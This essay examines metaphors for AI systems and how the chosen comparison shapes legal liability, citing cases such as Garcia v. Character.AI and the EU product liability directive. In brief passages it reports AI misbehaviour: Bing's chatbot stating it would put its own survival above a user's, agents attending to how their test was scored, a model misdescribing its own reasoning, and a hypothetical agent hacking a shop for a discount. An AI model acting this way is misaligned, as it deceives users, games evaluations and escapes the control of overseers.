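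Some people hope that AI will be better than employees because it will obey perfectly. Dean Ball wrote in 2025, before he worked at the White House and later OpenAI, that a chief executive's orders get somewhat distorted at each layer of management, while millions of agents would carry them out in unison. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi quote him in *AI as social technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) and reply that he misunderstands what staff do. The American War Production Board, for instance, had to balance the needs of the war against those of civilians. Staff who only obeyed would have left conflicts between the two unresolved, because no formula could settle the tradeoff and people at every level had to keep adjusting both the goals and the methods.

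### Corporations

An organisation can pursue a goal that none of its members holds personally, and its members together can know more than any one of them. Barak finds the comparison encouraging because people manage to control corporations anyway. The science fiction writer Charles Stross was more pessimistic in a 2017 talk, in which he called corporations "slow AI" that already pursue profit at people's expense.

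Both men can cite plenty of history, but all of it concerns organisations made up of people. The people who sign the contracts, drive the lorries and answer the phones can refuse, tell a journalist or take a long time, and a court can send a director to prison. In Ball's imaginary company, AI systems do that work, so most of these checks are gone. The comparison with corporations helps explain how people can gradually lose control through many sensible decisions, but it is a poor reason to expect that contracts and courts will be enough once few people are left in the company.

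### A cultural and social technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and their colleagues group language models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and think the debate about intelligent agents starts from a mistake. All of these technologies and institutions let people use information that other people have gathered. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application, for example, draws on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants and on the judgement of the workers who rated the model's answers.

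These technologies work by leaving things out. A buyer who knows the price of copper doesn't need to know what happened at the mine. But the omissions can cause problems. *AI as social technology* describes how traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners bought from farmers and mixed just enough good grain into the poorer grain for the whole load to earn a higher grade. The farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how. A language model also compresses what it learns, and Farrell and colleagues expect it to be most accurate in situations common in its training data and least accurate in rare or new ones.

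They conclude that AI could change society as profoundly as print or markets did, and that people should build institutions to limit the damage, as they did with libel law for print and insurance for bank deposits. They think stories about superintelligent agents distract from this work. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2025), a statistician and one of the paper's four authors, writes more bluntly that worrying about language models becoming uncontrollable makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues going feral. He denies that the models have goals even in the way a thermostat does. He argues that a model prompted to be an agent only produces the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent.

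A card catalogue is a reasonable comparison for a model that only writes text. But a system that runs a model in a loop to book a flight keeps trying until the traveller has a ticket, so it pursues a goal at least as clearly as a thermostat does. Unlike a card catalogue, such a system can also be given the means to spend money or break into other computer systems.

Farrell and Shalizi knew about such agents when they wrote in 2026, but they still call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They cite research suggesting that models become less coherent, a "hot mess", the longer they reason. If so, confused accidents should be more common than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. That would be somewhat reassuring about a takeover, but confused accidents can still cause trouble, as when Summer Yue had to run to her computer.

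Farrell's Programmable Mutter post *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* also argues that language models pass on knowledge more than they discover it, because they don't get the direct feedback that children get from trying things out in the world. This argument is weaker for programming and mathematics, where a model can train on tasks that a computer can mark and learn from whether its answer works. It remains plausible for subjects such as history or cooking, where a computer can't check answers so easily.

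A philosophical objection to the library view is that models can introduce new names. Suppose you describe an unusual beetle to a model, and it invents a name and uses it correctly for the rest of the conversation. No author in its training data used that name for that beetle. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that new sentences alone don't refute the library view, because they can get their meaning from old ones. But it finds that explaining new names in the same way becomes so complicated that the view loses much of its appeal. Supposing that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions gives a simpler and more predictive explanation. This is evidence that it has them only for people who think it is correct to ascribe such states wherever doing so explains behaviour well.

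### A parrot

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot". They meant that it strings together sequences of words from its training data based on how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. They warned that such models would repeat the prejudices in their data, use a lot of energy and mislead people who take fluent writing as a sign that somebody means it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) still cites the parrot as a warning against treating fluency as understanding. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to question studies in which models stand in for human participants.

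Later research has made it hard to believe that language models only stitch text together. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model received no rules and no picture of the board, yet it almost always predicted legal moves. The researchers could work out from its internal activity whether each square was empty or which colour of piece it held, with fewer than 2% of squares wrong. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predictions changed to moves legal in the new position. The network that learned to add modulo 113 also did more than stitch its answers together.

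But these internal models can be faulty. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. It gave almost perfect directions, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible streets. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to about 67%.

The parrot comparison still fits some outputs well, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried the 1. A model can compute an answer properly and then parrot the explanation. This is a good reason to distrust what models say about themselves, including any remark like the one made by Clark's hammer. It is much weaker evidence about what they can do, since even a system that only repeated commands from its training data could delete a mailbox.

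### An actor

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, and two colleagues proposed in *Nature* in 2023 thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot may say it has thought of one without having settled on anything. If you ask for the answer, then go back to the same point and ask again, it may name a different object each time, and each will fit its earlier answers. Shanahan and his colleagues concluded that a chatbot is more like a range of possible characters than a single one, and that this range narrows as the conversation goes on.

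The idea that models learn many characters helps to explain why Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user in early 2023 that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Many stories feature threatened machines, and the conversation had set up a similar scene. OpenAI also found a "toxic persona" inside models trained on bad advice, which supports this idea. Archer and Suhendra's idea of "plot extenders" is similar.

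Shanahan and his colleagues warned that a threat can be dangerous even if it is only part of a performance, since a chatbot that plays a character fighting for survival could do as much harm as a person who really is fighting for it. An actor who plays a murderer uses a blunt knife and drops the role afterwards, but a coding agent's commands take effect on real computers, and there may be nobody behind the role who knows it is a role.

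Role-play also explains the results of some kinds of training better than others. The system steering the boat in CoastRunners wasn't trained on stories, so it can't have been playing a character when it circled. It repeated whatever had earned points. The Hugging Face agents' focus on how their test was scored looks more like that than like role-play, although both causes could have contributed. Giving a model a more ethical character to play might not remove a habit that its training rewards.

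### Do comparisons affect trust?

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the comparisons people choose for AI are related to their attitudes toward it. They recruited 12,933 Americans through the research website Prolific, about 1,000 in each of 12 months. The samples closely matched the country in gender, ethnicity, education and age. Participants completed the phrase "AI is like", gave a reason, and then answered questions about how much they trusted AI and whether they intended to use it. The researchers excluded 276 answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them.

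The researchers classed a comparison as human-like or not by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". For example, "He is a teacher" is much more likely than "It is a teacher". By this measure, the share of human-like comparisons rose by 34% over the period. People also apparently came to describe AI as friendlier, but not as more capable. The average warmth of the comparisons, which the researchers scored from the words people used, rose by 41%, while their average competence fell by 8%.

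Frequency of AI use, age, gender, ethnicity and the month of the survey together accounted for 12% of the variation in people's trust in AI and 10% of the variation in their willingness to use it. Adding the type of comparison people made and its scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised these figures to 21% and 18%. Warmth and competence mattered more than human-likeness. People who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less.

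Cheng and colleagues say that these correlations can't show what causes what. Someone may trust AI because she thinks of it as a friend, or call it a friend because it has helped her. Completing the phrase first may also have influenced the later answers. About four-fifths of the variation in trust remained unexplained, so changing the word people use for AI would probably change their trust only a little. The researchers suggest that "tool" may be more accurate than "genie" or "god", but their survey measured what people think of AI, not how AI behaves.

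### Using several comparisons

Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, sorts the metaphors of political debate into 49 types and starts from the principle that each one highlights some features of its subject and hides others. If we call AI development a race, for example, speed stands out and safety recedes. Since different comparisons hide different things, it makes sense to choose one for the question at hand:

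| Comparison | Question it helps with | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Car or airplane | How can people find and fix a fault? | It suggests a design in which engineers can look the fault up |
| Creature | How cautious should people be with something they can't fully predict? | It brings in drives that animals got from evolution |
| Species | What happens if copies spread beyond their owner's reach? | A model still needs somebody's computers |
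| Domesticated animal | How can people use something that partly decides for itself? | Its skills differ from ours, and it changes slowly |
| Employee | Which actions need a second person's approval? | Wages, reputation and shame help keep employees honest |
| Corporation | How can people lose control one sensible decision at a time? | It consists of people who can refuse |
| Library, print or market | Whose knowledge is in the system, and who profits from it? | A library doesn't act on what it holds |
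| Parrot | When should people distrust fluent text? | It hides the computation that produces many correct answers |
| Actor | Why does a model's character change with the conversation? | An actor knows that the play is a play |

Several comparisons work well together when they concern different decisions. Suppose a hospital wants an agent to arrange appointments. Comparing the agent to a parrot is a reminder that a polite letter may give the wrong date. Comparing it to an employee suggests that it should not be able to both change a patient's record and approve the change. Comparing it to a library suggests checking how well it serves patients with rare conditions, who appear less often in its training data.

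Combining comparisons is less useful when they lead to different answers to the same question. If the hospital asks whether the agent will resist being switched off, comparing it to a creature suggests that it might, while comparing it to a library suggests that it won't. Nobody can average these answers into an estimate. The hospital would have to test the agent and keep a switch that the agent can't reach.

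AI agents can act, and people can make a thousand identical copies of one overnight, so a fault in one can appear in thousands of places at once, and so can its repair. Comparisons to animals, employees, corporations and books all miss this combination, because only books can be copied that easily and they don't act. A computer worm does act and copy itself. In 1988 Robert Morris, a student at Cornell University, released one that disrupted thousands of computers. But Morris had written its instructions himself, and other programmers took the worm apart within days and worked out how to stop it, whereas nobody can yet read a large model's weights in that way.

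## What does the choice of comparison change in law and responsibility?

In 1990 an American jury convicted Robert Morris of a crime for releasing a computer worm. He had misjudged how fast it would copy itself, but an appeal court ruled the next year that this did not excuse him, because he had meant to get into other people's computers without permission. Nobody doubted that Morris had written the worm, but it is harder to say who should be held responsible for a program when nobody wrote the rules it follows.

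### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can justly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. He starts from the principle that people are responsible for something only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating instructions show who had control. If someone burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way, he is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

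Matthias imagines office-tower lifts that learn by trial and error to shorten waiting times. One day they leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the system had changed its own settings since it was installed, so nobody could have predicted this wait. In another example, a robot pet that has learned to gallop to save its battery runs into a child. Matthias calls the lack of anyone to hold responsible in such cases a "responsibility gap". He thinks society will have to find a way to deal with it, because giving up learning machines is not realistic.

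Unlike the lifts, most language models have fixed weights once they are in use. But their developers can't foresee everything the models will do, so the argument still applies.

The argument is weak where it moves from not foreseeing an event to having no control over the risk. A guard dog's owner can't foresee every bite, but she can keep the dog on a leash. The lift manufacturer could foresee that a system learning by trial and error would sometimes leave people waiting, and it could have added an ordinary rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes.

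In a footnote, Matthias grants that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this a different point and doubts that a safer system is always available. His critics can reply that it is the main point. A company that chooses to release a product, knowing that it can't predict how the product will behave, knows the most important fact about its choice. That choice seems to meet Matthias's own conditions for responsibility.

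This reply does not cover every case. Matthias also describes a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its makers have tuned it to raise false alarms rather than miss tumours, which seems right. A healthy patient who gets a false alarm still suffers, but it would be unfair to blame anyone. She may still want an explanation, money for the work she missed, and some assurance that people will improve the program. A company can owe her these things without having done anything wrong.

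### Keeping people answerable

In a 2010 essay, "Robots Should Be Slaves", the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that people, and never the robot, should answer for what a robot does, because people make and own robots and determine their goals directly or indirectly. Calling a robot a person, she argued, would let people pass the blame to it. By "slaves" she meant that robots are property, and she later regretted using a word so closely tied to the history of human slavery.

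Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for harm. In a 2017 resolution on robots, the European Parliament pointed out that ordinary liability rules have shortcomings when robots learn from their own experience and behave unpredictably (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Parliament also suggested considering a legal status called "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots. Bryson and two lawyers, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, objected that companies could use this status to escape liability. A company could give its riskiest work to an electronic person with hardly any money, and victims would have to sue a machine that couldn't pay them. The EU did not create the status.

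Air Canada made a similar argument in a small claims case. Its website chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could apply for a reduced fare after his trip. The airline's rules did not allow this, and it refused to pay. The Canadian tribunal that decided the case in 2024 said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

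Bryson's argument is about whom people *should* hold responsible, so it doesn't require owners to have full control. Making them pay may even be most useful when their control is poor, because it gives them a reason to improve that control or leave the machine off. But the argument doesn't settle who counts as the owner. One company may train a model, another may build an agent around it, and a third may use that agent to serve its customers.

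Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers, after more than 100 rejections that he blamed on discrimination. In 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let him proceed with the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to it. She contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants. The "agent" in her ruling was the company, not its software. A court can therefore recognise that a program does more than an ordinary tool and still hold people responsible for it.

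### The chatbot as a product

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google. She claimed, among other things, that the app was a defective product. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was a service and that what the chatbots wrote was protected speech.

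In *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case go ahead. The legal guidance that Florida follows doesn't define "product", but its examples include a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, so a board game may be a product even though the story it tells is not. Conway looked at an earlier Florida case in which a driver for the taxi service Lyft hit someone, and the victim blamed the distracting design of Lyft's app. The court had treated the app as a product because the claim concerned its design and not the information in it.

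Conway applied the same distinction to Character.AI. Garcia had complained about what the chatbots said, and also that the app did not check users' ages, did not let them exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human habits such as stuttering. Conway ruled that the app was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas expressed within it. This distinction is easier to draw for a missing age check than for a language model's replies. A habit of flattering users, for instance, comes from how developers trained the model, but users encounter it only in what the model writes.

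She also ruled that, on the facts alleged, the defendants owed a duty of care because releasing the app to the public had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. Under Florida law, this duty depends on whether someone's conduct creates a general "zone of risk", so Garcia did not have to show that anyone could have foreseen a particular conversation. This reasoning is a legal version of the main reply to Matthias.

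The defendants had compared the chatbots with characters in video games and with people on social media, since American courts protect both games and social media as speech. Conway replied that the question was *how* the app was similar to these things, not whether it was. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas, so the defendants had to explain why words put together by a language model do so too. Hesse would have approved of this reasoning, because Conway was asking whether the chatbot shares the feature for which games are protected. Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech.

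The case summary *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the American free speech organisation FIRE, calls Judge Conway's analysis of this issue cursory. The law professor Eric Goldman warned that early victories like this one may give people false hope about the long-run success of such lawsuits (*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). At this stage Conway had to accept Garcia's allegations as true, so she did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

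The case ended without a jury verdict. In January 2026 the two sides agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports. The companies also agreed to settle lawsuits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The terms are secret, and the court filings contain no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026).

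JURIST also quotes an argument against the strict liability that Garcia wanted, which can make a company pay even if it was not careless. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argues that courts see the harm but can't know enough to weigh all the consequences of making companies pay for it. Companies might then withhold AI systems that do more good than harm. He has a point, since patients may well sue when a diagnostic program fails them but have no reason to go to court when it saves their lives. But the same is true of cars and medicines. Strict product liability also requires the victim to prove a defect, so a company does not have to pay for every harm its product causes.

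### When judges choose a comparison

Judges often decide cases about new technology by comparing it with something older, and the comparison can determine who wins. Matthijs Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of search engines, which American courts in the 2000s tended to treat like newspaper editors. In 2007, a federal court in Delaware dismissed a lawsuit by Christopher Langdon, who wanted to force Google to carry his political advertisements. The court relied on an earlier ruling that the state can't tell a newspaper what to print. If it had compared Google with a telephone company, which has to carry everyone's calls, Langdon would have had a much better chance.

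Chatbots raise a similar question under Section 230, a 1996 American law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. If courts treat a chatbot like a search engine, its maker will probably be protected, as The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* explains. If they decide the chatbot helps create the content, its maker may be liable for what the chatbot writes. The second view seems to fit better when a chatbot makes up a false accusation that appears on no website.

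Maas also describes a dispute over copyright. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of their pictures. Defenders of the programs compared them to an art inspector who only takes measurements. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about a similar comparison in cases about language models. William Alsup wrote that authors' complaint about a model learning from their books was no different from a complaint about schools teaching children to write well. Two days later, Vince Chhabria called this a poor analogy because a child can't produce countless competing works. Both ruled that the training in their cases was lawful, but Chhabria did so largely because the authors had offered too little evidence that it would harm their sales. An author with better evidence of that harm might win before Chhabria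 but lose before Alsup.

### Europe's rules on defective products

The EU now counts software, including AI systems, as a product under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), whether it runs on the customer's own device or over the internet. The directive treats the company that provides an AI system as its manufacturer. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

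The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date. A 1985 directive still covers earlier products. Each country has to pass its own law to put the new rules into effect. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, and in early December Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not yet published a draft.

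A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that the factors courts must consider include the product's ability to keep learning after release. The directive's introduction adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. So if Matthias's robot pet injured a child in the EU, its manufacturer could not escape liability just because the robot had taught itself to gallop.

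Manufacturers also remain responsible for longer. Under the directive, a product is within its manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can send it updates. If a defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control or from a missing safety update, the manufacturer can no longer defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

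A customer can't search a model's weights for a defect, but the directive partly makes up for this by letting courts order companies to hand over evidence. Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* explains that a court presumes a defect if the company refuses, or if the victim shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules. A court can also presume one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

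One defence could bring back part of Matthias's gap. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although countries may restrict this defence. Suppose a company had trained a model on insecure code in 2024, and the model had then given a customer dangerous medical advice. The company might have argued that no scientist knew such training could have this effect. The customer could have answered that a few medical questions would have revealed it. A court would then have to decide whether a defect is discoverable if a simple test would reveal it but nobody has a reason to run the test.

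The directive also does not cover discrimination, invasions of privacy or purely financial losses. Only people can claim under it, so a business in Hugging Face's position could not. It covers the destruction of private data, such as the contents of a personal mailbox, unless the owner can restore the data for free. The European Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so other claims depend mostly on each country's existing law.

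Britain may follow the EU. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed treating software and AI as products too. Its consultation runs until January 2027, and the government would have to decide on any change.

The directive uses the EU AI Act's definition of an "AI system", which is a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". It must also infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. Autonomy means some independence from human involvement, and adaptiveness means that the system can change through learning while in use. Because adaptiveness is optional, a model with fixed weights still counts as an AI system, though a conventional autopilot that only follows rules written by engineers does not.

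Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system works towards "explicit or implicit objectives". An American statute that the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida quoted in Garcia's case uses the phrase "human-defined objectives" instead. That phrase fits a tool better than it fits the Hugging Face agents, which seemed interested in how their test was scored, though nobody had written down that aim for them. The European wording covers both tools and agents like these. The Act treats AI systems as able to act with some independence, but it places its duties on the companies and people who build and use them.

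### An agent makes a bad purchase

Suppose Ines asks an AI agent to buy a charger for her electric bicycle. The agent orders one with the wrong voltage, although the shop's page states the voltage correctly. When Ines plugs it in, the battery catches fire and damages her neighbour's kitchen. The details of the law vary by country, but the comparison a court chooses could determine whom the neighbour can sue.

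If the court treats the agent like a defective car, he can sue the company that provides the agent. He would argue that people are entitled to expect a shopping agent to check the voltage, especially if the company advertises that the agent finds compatible parts. The company might reply that the agent only supplied information, which the directive does not count as a product. That reply would be stronger for a chatbot that recommends a charger than for an agent that buys one. The company might also say that Ines should have read the label before plugging the charger in, and she might have to pay for part of the damage if she was careless.

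If the court treats the agent like a dog, Ines is more likely to pay. French law holds the owner of an animal, or whoever is using it, liable for the damage it does, even if it has escaped. In England a dog owner's liability often depends on whether she knew about the dangerous trait, so Ines might not pay for the first fire but might pay for a second. The breeder usually owes nothing. But Ines may not be the owner in this comparison. The company runs the agent on its own computers and can retrain it or switch it off, so the company resembles someone who keeps a dog and hires it out by the hour.

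Employers are generally liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employers did nothing wrong themselves. If a court treated the agent like an employee, it would ask whether a careful purchasing clerk would have checked the voltage. A careful clerk would have, so Ines would have to pay as the employer. The court might instead decide that the company had lent her the agent, in which case the company would have to pay. Employers can also escape liability for acts that have little to do with the job, and lawyers could dispute whether that exception covers an agent that hacked into the shop to get a discount.

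| The agent is like | Who probably pays the neighbour | What he has to show |
|---|---|---|
| A defective car | The company that provides the agent | The agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect |
| A dog | Ines, unless the company counts as its keeper | The agent caused the damage and, in some countries, its keeper knew of the danger |
| An employee | Ines, or the company if the agent is on loan | A careful clerk would not have made the mistake |

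Now suppose there is no fire, but the agent orders 400 chargers for €14,000. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so Ines has to rely on other law. In England, for example, SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* explains that economic losses from AI raise questions about professional negligence and false statements. But first, someone has to decide whether she owes the shop the money.

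In 2019, a Singapore court considered whether Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, had been entitled to cancel sales that trading programs agreed at about 250 times the market price after a fault on the exchange. The judge, Simon Thorley, compared the programs to a robot that assembles cars and to a kitchen blender. Because he regarded them as mere machines, he asked what the programmer had known when writing the software. He found that Quoine should not have cancelled the sales, and an appeal court upheld this part of his decision in 2020. Thorley limited his reasoning to programs that do only what their programmers have told them to do, and left open how the law should treat AI that could be said to have a mind of its own.

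If Ines's agent is like the blender, the order is hers, just as it would be if she had typed 400 by mistake. If it is like an employee, she may still have to pay if she let the shop believe the agent could buy on her behalf. So the two comparisons may lead to the same result. In the EU she could probably return the chargers, because consumers have 14 days to cancel most online purchases. The owner of a bicycle shop who used the same agent would not have that right and would have to check her contract with the agent's provider.

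Courts can use different comparisons for different things the agent does. Carmakers pay for defects partly because they can find and correct them. Dog owners pay because they control the dog, and employers because they supervise their staff and profit from the work. With an AI agent, several people share these powers. The company can add a voltage check for every customer overnight, while Ines can set a spending limit or insist on approving each order. It would be reasonable to hold the company responsible for how the agent chooses and Ines for the permissions she gives it.

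Whichever comparison a court uses, victims can be compensated only if someone is able to pay. Many countries require drivers and airlines to carry insurance because a crash can cost far more than they own. If an AI agent did more damage than its provider and insurers could pay for, many victims would get little or nothing. The provider would also have less reason to prevent the worst accidents, because it can't lose more than it has.
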